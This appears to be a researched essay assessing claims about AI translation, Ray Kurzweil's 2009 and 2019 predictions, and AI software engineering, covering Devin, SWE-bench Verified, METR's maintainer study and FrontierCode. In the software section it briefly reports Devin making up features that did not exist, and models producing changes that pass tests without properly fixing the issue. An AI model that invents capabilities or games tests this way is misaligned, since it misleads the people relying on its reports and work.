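The standard test somewhat overstates the evidence for the result on meaning in whole articles, because four people judged the same 50 articles and their 178 decisive choices were not fully independent. The result for English is too lopsided for this to matter much.

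### Texts that were never Chinese

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, criticized the test set because journalists had written only half of it in Chinese. The other half was English news that translators had put into Chinese for the 2017 conference, so Microsoft's system was translating it back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and here the half first written in Chinese had a vocabulary about 13% more varied, by a standard measure.

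For their own test, Toral and colleagues recruited two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology. They read up to 49 articles in order, with the surrounding sentences visible, and ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations. The table gives scores calculated from these rankings, where higher is better.

| Texts and raters | Human | Microsoft | Significant? |
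|---|---|---|---|
| First written in English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| First written in Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| First written in Chinese, professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| First written in Chinese, non-professionals | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

By Microsoft's definition, the system reached parity on texts originally written in English but not on those originally written in Chinese. On the Chinese texts, it still reached parity if only the non-professionals' rankings counted. The non-professionals gave more judgements than the professionals (2,088 against 1,785), so a smaller sample doesn't explain that result. They also agreed with one another less, scoring 0.13 against the professionals' 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

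The comparison included only two professionals, so it provides little evidence about translators in general, but other research has found a similar pattern. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirmed that crowd workers tend to prefer literal machine translations to human ones that depart from the reference text. A good translator often deliberately departs from the original wording, and an untrained rater may take that for a mistake.

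Toral and colleagues got the most telling result by reanalysing the scores that Microsoft's crowd workers had given to single sentences, using only sentences first written in Chinese. The human translation scored about five points in 100 higher on these, a significant difference. The claim of parity therefore fails on text originally written in Chinese, even with Microsoft's own raters, slider and definition. This seems to conflict with the slight lead for the machine that Läubli and colleagues found on single sentences, but that part of their test had only 189 decisive choices, too few to rule out a small human advantage.

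Microsoft had met its criteria in March 2018, and publishing them with the data let others see how narrow they were. The system had not reached "human parity in translating Chinese news" as most readers would understand it, which would mean testing it on articles written by Chinese journalists and having someone who can judge the translations read them from beginning to end.

### Harder tests, and references made by machines

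WMT has since changed its methods in ways that answer most of these criticisms. Until 2022 its evaluations still included crowd ratings by people who saw only one language, but it now uses professional translators who can see the source text. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) invited systems for 30 language pairs, picked harder texts and presented them as whole documents. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) had given the previous year's paper the subtitle *The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet*, where LLM stands for large language model and MT for machine translation.

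The systems improved while the tests became harder, so scores from different years don't show how fast the systems improved. The organizers' descriptions are more useful. For general text, the terminology organizers at WMT (2025) saw "nearly human quality", at least in languages with plenty of training data. For science, finance and law, where a translator must use the correct term consistently, they considered the task "far from being solved". Inconsistent names, like the three given to the app, would be embarrassing in a news story but could lead to a court case if they referred to a party in a contract.

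Translation quality also lags for languages with little training data. Hassan and colleagues noted in 2018 that quality varied between languages roughly in line with the amount of translated text available for training.

Averages can hide remaining errors. In its call for test suites (sets of sentences built around one difficulty), WMT (2025) said that ordinary test sets sometimes fail to distinguish machine output from human translation. Yet a fluent sentence among good ones may still be seriously misleading. Bar-Hillel gave the same warning in 1960, arguing against programs that produced smooth text with perhaps 5% of the sentences wrong. Readers at least know to be careful with a clumsy translation. Bar-Hillel preferred a machine that gave a human editor several options to one that produced grammatical text that hid its uncertainty.

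The 2026 conference met in Budapest in late October, according to WMT (2026). The organizers planned to have people compare translations from nearly every entered system side by side. They also changed the reference translations, which WMT told participants are now machine output that people have corrected or that software has selected and checked. Some language pairs were likely to have no references. A system that scores higher than such a reference has not beaten a translator who worked from scratch.

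That makes the test less useful for settling a bet on human parity. In 2018 the dispute was about whether the human translation was better, but by 2026 the field's main annual evaluation no longer included an independent human translation for comparison. A forecaster who wants a verdict now has to commission a human translation, and pay enough to be sure that the translator doesn't start from a machine's draft.

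### Reading, editing and signing

People who use translations rarely need human parity. Someone reading a foreign news site or a hotel review wants to know roughly what it says and can tolerate odd phrasing and an occasional mistake. The public versions of Microsoft's and Google's systems were widely used for such reading in 2018, when they scored about 13 points below a professional in Microsoft's test.

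Professional translators who correct machine output need it to save them time. Suppose that checking a machine's sentence takes 40% as long as translating it from scratch, and that the translator retranslates every bad sentence from scratch. Editing then saves time as long as fewer than 60% of the sentences are bad. A system can therefore save them time even if it makes far more mistakes than a person would.

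In the 1960s, ALPAC ran its own experiment and found that editing a machine translation took as long as translating the text from scratch. The committee also quotes the physicist R. T. Beyer, who had spent at least as much time on editing as a full translation would have taken.

By 2018, the quality of edited machine translation was no longer a serious obstacle to using it. In Microsoft's ratings, human editing raised the score of Google's output from 54.1 to 67.3, 1.2 points below the translation made from scratch. That gap was significant in the combined result but not in most of the separate rounds. The ratings do not measure how long the editing took, so they are not evidence that it was cheaper than translating from scratch. WMT used corrected machine output as its reference in 2026, which suggests that its organizers think editing is worthwhile.

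Medical and legal texts need the strictest threshold, because the reader often can't detect a mistake and may be harmed by it. A patient who doesn't speak English can't tell that a translated leaflet gives the wrong dose. A system's average quality is a poor measure of this risk. If 99% of its sentences are right and errors are independent, about 18% of 20-sentence leaflets will contain at least one error.

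In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule on discrimination in health care that covers hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. They must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. US immigration rules have long gone further for foreign-language documents, requiring a translator to certify that the English version is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate it.

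No benchmark score can satisfy requirements like these, because a person must take responsibility. A forecast that hospitals will rely on unreviewed machine translation of consent forms is therefore partly a forecast of what regulators will allow.

### Verdicts on "machines translate as well as people"

The table shows how the claim fares under different thresholds. The feasibility date is the least certain because it rests on a 2025 statement by WMT's organizers that general translation was close to human quality. That suggests a leading lab could probably have matched professional translators in at least some major languages if it had concentrated on them. The 1954 entry is generous, since nobody at the demonstration compared the machine with a human translator.

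| Threshold | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | General text in major languages, against professionals | Probably met by 2025 |
| Demonstration | Sentences chosen by the developers | Met in January 1954 |
| Benchmark | Microsoft's definition, for single sentences of news | Met in March 2018 |
| Benchmark | Whole articles first written in Chinese, judged by professionals | Not met in 2018; by 2025 systems were close for general text in major languages |
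| Reliability | Correct and consistent terms in science, finance and law | Not met in 2025 |
| Deployment | Everyday reading | In wide use by 2018, before systems matched professionals |
| Deployment | Drafts for human editors | In use by the mid-1960s at a higher cost than contract translation |
| Deployment | Critical health documents with no human review | Ruled out by the US rule of 2024 for the organizations it covers |

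## Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, marked by himself and by others

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would commonly talk to foreigners through telephones that translated their speech. The book made more than a hundred other predictions for that year, about computers, education, business, warfare and the arts. Kurzweil later judged 86% of his predictions for 2009 correct or nearly so, while volunteers passed only 42%. Both marked the same predictions against events in roughly the same years, so most of the difference must come from how they marked.

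### Kurzweil's own marking

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, divided the text into 147 predictions and gave a verdict and evidence for each. He marked 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups together make up the 86%. Others often repeat this figure, as Dan Luu notes in *futurist predictions*, which quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis calling it "stunning".

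Kurzweil usually used the rating "essentially correct" for predictions that were late. For example, he had predicted that supercomputers would reach 20 petaflops (20 million billion calculations per second) by 2009. The machine he cites from that time ran at a little over one petaflop, but IBM was building a 20-petaflop computer due to start operating in 2012.

He defends the category by citing his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, which means convincing judges in conversation that it is human. If a computer passes in 2033, Kurzweil writes, Kapor will win the money, but Kurzweil's vision of the future will still have been right, because his critics think he is wrong by centuries. That is a fair answer to those critics, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a date, and Kurzweil explains in the same essay that he took up forecasting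 because most inventions fail through bad timing. Lateness has little effect on his total, which would still be 78% if all 12 of these predictions counted as wrong.

### The volunteers' marking

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, began by marking ten randomly chosen predictions himself. He judged five more or less true and four more or less false, and could not classify one. He then asked for help on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and on a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people volunteered and nine sent in verdicts.

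Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013) describes how he split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave each volunteer a list in a different random order. The volunteers marked each statement as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or "cannot decide". They gave 531 verdicts in total, about three per statement, and one person marked all 172.

Under the rules, volunteers counted any prediction that had come true by 2011, two years after Kurzweil's date, but did not give him the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. They had to interpret words such as "most" and "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have.

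A separate group marked the statements on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earn points. Because they could choose which statements to mark, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats the volunteers' result as less rigorous. The table combines figures from that paper and from Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013) with Kurzweil's own.

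| Who marked | Number of items | True or mostly true | False or mostly false | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% "partially correct" |
| Armstrong alone | 10 | 5 items | 4 items | 1 item |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% | 11% "cannot decide" |
| Youtopia | 171 | 30% | 57% | 13% |

Other outsiders were also harsher than Kurzweil. The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp, writing for Forbes, had found most of the predictions wrong.

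Armstrong published no overall measure of how much the nine volunteers agreed. One reader's first impression from his data was that they disagreed more than the Youtopia markers, whose 33 second opinions matched the first ones fairly well. Another LessWrong reader marked the same ten predictions as Armstrong and passed only two. Armstrong had passed a prediction if most of it was right, but this reader required every part to be right, a difference that can by itself more than halve a score.

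Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The judgment of his self-assessment has better support than the judgment of his forecasting, because nobody had marked other forecasters from 1999 in the same way, and it is hard to tell in hindsight how many of the predictions were easy.

### How many predictions the book contains

The two main markings may not cover quite the same set of predictions, and Kurzweil himself has used different totals. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, which calls scoring him "a difficult and contentious exercise", reports his own marking of 108 predictions from the same book. He marked 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, or 94% in total.

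Splitting a passage into more statements can raise or lower the score. Kurzweil predicted "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. He counts this as one prediction and marks it wrong. Armstrong's list splits it into two statements, and one of his volunteers reported marking the first false and the second true.

The different totals can't explain most of the gap. If Armstrong's 172 statements were Kurzweil's 147 with some of them split up, and all 25 extra statements were false, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still be 74% of the total, far above 42%.

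### Disputes about whether a thing existed

Kurzweil predicted "very small, inexpensive, palm-sized devices" that would read books, signs and displays aloud to blind people. He marked this correct because his own company had begun selling such a device in 2008, and he wrote that it could read signs and cash machine screens.

Armstrong broadly agreed, but he noted that such products cost about $600 and, as far as he could tell, could not read most signs in a form that blind people could use. The stricter LessWrong reader leaned towards marking the prediction false because he did not know of a cheap device that could do it reliably. This dispute is mostly about facts, and testing a device on street signs could settle it, although people would still have to agree on what "inexpensive" meant.

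### Disputes about "commonly" and "most"

Kurzweil predicted that translating telephone technology would be "commonly used for many language pairs" in 2009, and he marked the prediction essentially correct. For that year he cites phone apps that translated speech between English and two other languages, Arabic and Spanish. The Spanish app, Jibbigo, added Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic in 2010 and became the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. Kurzweil admits that people could argue about how common such translation was, but points out that he did not say "ubiquitous".

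A critic can accept that all these apps existed and still mark the prediction false. One reader who commented on Armstrong's results complained that Kurzweil seems to call a thing "common" once it is on sale, whatever it costs and however few people have it. Jibbigo's place in an app chart shows that many people downloaded it, but not that they regularly held conversations through it. Another reader wrote around 2020 that people had only started using translation apps in ordinary conversation in the previous few years, so by that standard the prediction came true about a decade late.

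Kurzweil doesn't apply his own standard consistently. He predicted that deaf people would "commonly use portable speech-to-text listening machines". He marked this only partially correct because the software existed but its maker had not yet aimed it at deaf customers, so its use was not "common". His next prediction was that these machines would also translate and so would be "commonly used by hearing people as well". He marked that one correct, citing Jibbigo, although he had marked the translating telephone only "essentially correct" based on the same app.

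Kurzweil was even more generous about video calls. He marked as correct the prediction that phone communication "routinely includes high-resolution moving images", although he wrote that most American mobile networks did not yet offer video calling. Part of his evidence was that more than 22 million people were online on Skype as he wrote and could send video if they had the equipment. That figure does little to show how many calls included video.

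Kurzweil and Armstrong disagree less sharply about dictation. Kurzweil predicted that "the majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition", and that the software would be far more accurate than human transcribers. In 2010 he pointed to a dictation app that became one of the most popular free iPhone apps in December 2009, but he accepted that most text was not dictated and marked the prediction partially correct. Armstrong marked it false because keyboards were still everywhere and official American tests showed that the software was far less accurate than people. Both accept that dictation software existed and that most people still typed, but they differ over whether an existing product deserves some credit when the prediction was about the majority of text. Kurzweil leaves partially correct predictions out of his 86%, so this dispute doesn't contribute to the gap.

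Kurzweil did not count his highway prediction as correct just because self-driving technology existed. He had predicted roads with sensors that would guide a car while its driver could "sit back and relax". By late 2010 he could cite the US military's desert races, the 140,000 miles driven by Google's cars, and four driverless vans that had travelled 13,000 km from Italy to China. He still marked the prediction wrong, "about ten years off", and Armstrong also marked it false. The corrected date was close to when driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix, in 2020, but those cars do not rely on sensors in the road.

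### How much of the gap comes from accepting existence

Kurzweil's chapters on computers, disabilities, communication and business contain 75 of his 147 predictions. He marked 64 of those 75 (85%) as correct or essentially correct, close to his overall score.

In about eight of those 64, Kurzweil predicted wide use, but his evidence mainly shows that a product existed. Two are about translation and two about video on phone calls. The others concern computers in clothing and jewellery, face recognition, reading software for students and virtual chat rooms. He writes that face recognition systems are available "even if not widely used yet".

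If all eight were marked wrong, Kurzweil's score in these chapters would fall from 85% to 75%. If the volunteers' 42% also holds for these chapters, counting predictions as correct because the technology existed explains about a quarter of the gap between his score and theirs. A harsher marker might find twice as many such cases, but they would still explain only about half the gap.

About eight other predictions pass because Kurzweil gives a noun a very broad meaning. "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" is correct if cameras and music players count as portable computers. He says people typically have about a dozen computers on and around them, but he reaches that number partly by counting several in one device. He supports "at least half of all transactions are conducted on-line" largely by citing trading in currencies and other financial markets, which few readers in 1999 would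 have thought of first.

Kurzweil also predicted that the average household would have more than a hundred computers. He cited an estimate of about 30 per home, counting the chips in appliances, and added about three dozen for a car. That makes roughly 66 for a home with one car, but he marked the prediction essentially correct.

If these eight failed as well, his score would be 64%. The remaining difference probably has several causes. Kurzweil had no "cannot decide" verdict, and leaving out the volunteers' undecided verdicts would raise their score from 42% to 48%. The volunteers must also have marked some vague predictions as failures because of their rule against giving the benefit of the doubt. Some may not have known about new products, as one reader suggested. Kurzweil's evidence could correct such mistakes, but the volunteers did not have to read it before marking.

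### The predictions for 2019

The same book also contained predictions for 2019, and Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. About a quarter of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", and about half were "false". Kurzweil did considerably worse than he had for 2009, even though a longer forecast might have given late technologies time to arrive.

This time Armstrong measured agreement, using the standard deviation of the verdicts on a five-point scale. The standard deviation is 0 if everyone gives the same verdict and 2 if half say true and half say false. The average was 0.97, so the volunteers agreed only moderately.

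Five statements received a verdict of false from every volunteer who marked them. One was that a virtual environment for the whole sense of touch would be "widely available and fully convincing". No fully convincing version existed, so that prediction would have been false even without the requirement of wide availability. Kurzweil's longer forecasts were therefore too optimistic about both what engineers could build and how quickly people would use it.

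The volunteers disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about whether computing was so "everywhere" that a student without a computer was "rarely an issue". Kurzweil had given no number, so the volunteers had to decide how many students could lack a computer before "rarely" stopped being true.

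## Writing software: from staged demonstration to accepted code

The people who marked Kurzweil's predictions had to decide for themselves how much use of a technology was enough. In software, someone makes a similar decision about every piece of work. When a programmer proposes a change to an open-source program, a maintainer responsible for the code reads it and either merges it or asks for corrections. People judging a forecast that "AI can write software" can use the same threshold and check whether maintainers merge the AI's code. Until 2026, though, most of the public evidence came from company videos, small trials and automated tests.

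### The Devin video

On 12 March 2024 the American start-up Cognition introduced Devin, an agent with its own code editor, command line and web browser. The announcement, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), included videos of Devin building a website and fixing a bug in SymPy, a mathematics program. Cognition had also tried Devin on real jobs from Upwork, a site where customers hire freelancers, and Wu wrote that "it could do those too!"

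In the Upwork video, Devin gets a computer-vision model running, debugs code and writes a report on the results. The customer's post had instead asked the freelancer for "detailed instructions" for using an Amazon server to run the models in a certain repository (a project's store of code). According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the post and told it to "figure it out". One of the errors Devin fixed was in a file it had created itself. Carl Brown, the programmer behind the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, did what the customer wanted in about 30 minutes, while Devin's version took many hours.

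The slowness matters little for a demonstration, since an agent can work overnight, but the missing sentence is a bigger problem. Part of a freelancer's job is working out what the customer wants, and Cognition did that part for Devin and got it wrong. The video was fair evidence that an agent could get unfamiliar code running, but a forecaster could not cite it as a freelance job that AI had completed.

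Wu also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests. This was far above the previous best of 1.96%, but Devin still failed on about six issues in seven.

### A month of ordinary tasks

Cognition put Devin on general sale in December 2024. Three developers at the research lab Answer.AI then used it for a month on their own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) lists 20 tasks, of which Devin completed three.

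| Kind of task | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Devin did well on its first task, copying data from the note-taking program Notion into a Google spreadsheet and telling its user which buttons to click to set up the account. Later it spent more than a day trying to run several applications in a way the hosting company did not support, and made up features that did not exist. One developer worked for several hours on Devin's attempts at a new feature before giving up and writing it in about 90 minutes.

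Husain and colleagues found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work. None of the nine tasks involving existing code succeeded, but that is only weak evidence of a pattern. If the three successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, all three would have missed those nine about 14% of the time.

A developer at Liquid AI ran a smaller trial that December. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports one full success and one partial success in ten tasks, for $212. The developer merged the one successful change, the simplest of the ten, without modifying it.

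Across the two trials, Devin fully succeeded on four of 30 tasks, or 13%, almost exactly its benchmark score from the previous March. The match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and Cognition had nine months in between to improve the product. Even so, a buyer who had trusted the benchmark score rather than the videos would have known roughly what to expect.

### How SWE-bench Verified marks a change

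Each SWE-bench problem comes from an issue (a bug report or request on the code-sharing site GitHub) that programmers have since resolved. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Software then runs two sets of tests that the system hasn't seen. One set failed on the old code and should now pass. The other passed before and should still pass, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes, and nobody has to read the code to grade it.

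The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained some unfair problems, so OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 problems from the benchmark, with three engineers reviewing each one. In August 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon reported their scores on this version with almost every major release.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and asked other companies to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty problems and leaked answers. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. Engineers examined 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one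 case, the hidden tests used a function named `get_annotation`, but that name did not appear in the issue, so a programmer who fixed the bug with a differently named function would fail.

That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If all of them were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the leading model was already within three points of that.

Some models nevertheless solved problems that should have been nearly impossible. The benchmark's issues and their fixes are on public websites, where AI companies collect training data. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 such problems. In one, the tests required a setting that the issue didn't mention, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the program had introduced it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce one fix word for word when given only the problem's ID.

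OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

A forecast of "80% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of February 2026" still came true, because its resolution criteria would mention only the score. But the score was an unreliable measure of programming ability, because faulty tests lowered it, leaked answers raised it, and nobody can say exactly how far the two errors cancel out.

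### What maintainers accepted

Tests can also pass code that a maintainer would refuse. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, and 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, the newest from September 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual, and METR did not tell them which changes came from AI.

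METR also mixed in 47 changes by human programmers, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about details, so a rejection does not prove that a change is bad. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, half the human rate, the model scores 50%.

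After this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the code than when tests did. Without it, the gap was about 35 points. If *a* is the average test score and *m* the uncorrected acceptance rate, then *a* − *m* = 34.9 and *a* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2. Solving these gives an average test score of roughly 58% and a maintainer acceptance rate of roughly 23%, or 33% after the correction.

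The correction depends on only 47 human changes. The maintainers accepted 32 of them, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and the gap anywhere from 16 to 29 points. METR left this uncertainty out of its margin of error, but even a 16-point gap is large.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was code quality, which covers long-winded code and code that ignores the project's conventions. Some changes fixed the issue but broke something else. The most serious failures passed the tests without properly fixing the issue, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that these made up "a meaningful chunk". The reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more changes that didn't work. More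 of Claude Opus 4's failures were only about quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Claude models.

Many of the models' rejected changes needed more than a little polishing. METR had asked the maintainers how close each change was to one they could merge. When it counted every change that was more than 80% of the way there, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores. About 85% of the human changes met this easier standard.

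The study's most important limit is that each model had one attempt and got no comments. A human programmer usually gets a list of corrections and tries again, so METR measured how many first drafts were good enough, which is lower than the number of issues a model could eventually resolve. The maintainers also couldn't run their projects' automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the human changes. METR favoured the models in one way, by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests that they would normally require.

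METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the models are permanently unable to pass review. It also warns that newer models may do better. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when AI's capabilities double every three to six months. METR roughly estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon falls from about 50 minutes to 8 when its code is judged by maintainers instead of tests. At Becker's pace, that difference is 8 to 16 months of progress.

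### FrontierCode

In June 2026 Cognition published FrontierCode, a benchmark that tries to automate the maintainer's decision to accept or reject a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer lists the faults that would stop them merging a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero, and other changes earn marks for lesser qualities such as readability. Hidden tests check whether the code works, and a language model judges style. The AI system must usually write its own tests too, which the graders run on the old code. These tests should fail there, because a test that passes on broken code hasn't detected the fault.

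One task was to write a function that prints warnings and to use it for every warning in the program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The result looks the same on screen, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the change, and a test that checked only the current output would have missed it.

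Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (27 October 2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. The model solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Many criteria now check thoroughness, for example whether a system that learns of a bug in one place also fixes it in similar code nearby. The stricter standard widened the gap between models. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Chinese model Kimi K3 by 10 points on version 1.1 (54.6% against 44.2%) and by 28 points on version 2.0 (45.5% against 17.7%).

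In November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Maintainers would probably merge more than 49.1% of the model's changes, because a change that meets every blocking criterion still loses marks for minor faults. The score is the share of acceptable changes multiplied by their average mark. If acceptable changes earned 85% of the marks on average, about 58% of Fable 5.2's attempts would have been acceptable. The share can't be lower than 49.1%, because no change can earn more than full marks.

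It is harder to say how far this is from human performance. Lu and colleagues give no score for human programmers, and the maintainers in METR's study turned down about a third of the human changes they saw. Cognition also keeps the tasks secret so that models can't learn them in training, which makes them hard for others to check. Epoch AI, an independent research group, rates that version "Not enough info" in its review *FrontierCode 1.1*. It rates SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

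Cognition has changed its tone since 2024 and now writes that software engineering by agents "remains far from solved", partly because models struggle to work out what a user intends. In the Upwork video, its staff took over that part of the job from Devin.

### Epoch AI's own work

A software engineer's job includes more than code changes, so a claim about an AI "software engineer" needs a broader test. Epoch AI has tried such a test on its own jobs, though these are in research rather than software. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It judged the results by the standards it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

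*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports new results that Epoch published in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings.

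A model can average 82% without completing a single task to the required standard. Suppose a piece of work has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time. It would meet all ten only about 14% of the time. Such a model would be very useful to an editor who is happy to fix two things in ten, but most of its work would fail for an employer who cannot hand in anything with a serious fault.

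The test covers a few tasks at one small organization, and Epoch's staff have an interest in concluding that they are hard to replace. But they know better than any outsider what good work looks like there. The test also showed a gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra that the benchmark index had not.

### Two large rewrites

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running software written in JavaScript. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's code, about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig, into another language, Rust, in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

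*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the project, with support from a team. The article gives the AI cost as about $120,000, or 15 cents a line before wages, and includes an estimate that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

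The people in these projects did a different job from METR's maintainers. Sumner's port went through nearly 49,000 lines of the old code a day. Reading that much in eight hours would take 1.7 lines every second, so nobody can have reviewed the port line by line. GitHub's average of about 7,500 lines a day is also too much for one person to read carefully. An engineer in that position decides what to build, divides up the work, investigates failures and relies on automated checks for the rest.

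A rewrite suits this way of working because the old program already defines what the new one should do. The engineer can run both on the same input and compare the results. Nobody has to guess what a customer meant, a task Cognition says models still struggle with.

Supervised projects can also succeed despite many bad attempts. If half of a model's attempts at a task are acceptable, the attempts are independent, and a reliable check catches the bad ones, three attempts are enough for seven tasks in eight. Real attempts are less independent because a model often repeats its mistakes, which is when an engineer's comments help most. FrontierCode does not allow such retries, so a model that scores 49.1% there could still do most of the work on a large program.

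Both accounts come from people with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in 2025, and GitHub rebuilt the software behind an agent it sells. In both cases, the organization that produced the code also decided it was good enough. Lines of code are also a poor measure of achievement, because a wordier translation has more of them. Still, large working programs are hard to fake, and other people use both of these.

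### Verdicts on "AI can write software"

| Threshold | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Simple algorithms in Python, as in the 2016 survey | Met by 2021 |
| Demonstration | One real open-source issue, with no human help | Met by March 2024 |
| Demonstration | A freelance job as the customer described it | Not met by the Devin video |
| Benchmark | Half of SWE-bench Verified | Met around early 2025 |
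| Benchmark | 80% of SWE-bench Verified | Met by February 2026, with some leaked answers |
| Benchmark | A score of 50% on FrontierCode 2.0 | Just missed, with 49.1% in November 2026 |
| Reliability | First drafts that maintainers accept as often as human changes | Not met by models up to September 2025 |
| Reliability | Research work to Epoch's employee standard | Not met in November 2026 |
| Deployment | Suggestions for a programmer to check | Met by 2022, when GitHub put Copilot on general sale |
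| Deployment | An agent that anyone can hire | Met in December 2024, when most of its tasks still failed |
| Deployment | Rewriting a large program under an engineer's supervision | Met in 2026 |

The first demonstration entry may be too late, since the best system before Devin had already resolved a few SWE-bench issues.

The reliability entries are the most likely to be out of date. The newest model METR tested was more than a year old by December 2026, and the FrontierCode scores suggest that its successors write much better code. Repeating the study with current models could settle whether the entries still hold, especially if the maintainers reviewed each change twice, once as a first draft and again after the model had seen their comments. If AI matched the human changes only on the second review, a forecast that AI will write acceptable code would come true, but a forecast that it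 will do so without human help would still be open.

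## How the required success rate moves the date

If an AI agent has a 30% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of completing the task at least once in ten tries and about a one in 170,000 chance of completing it all ten times. In general, if the chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the chance of succeeding every time is *p*ᵏ.

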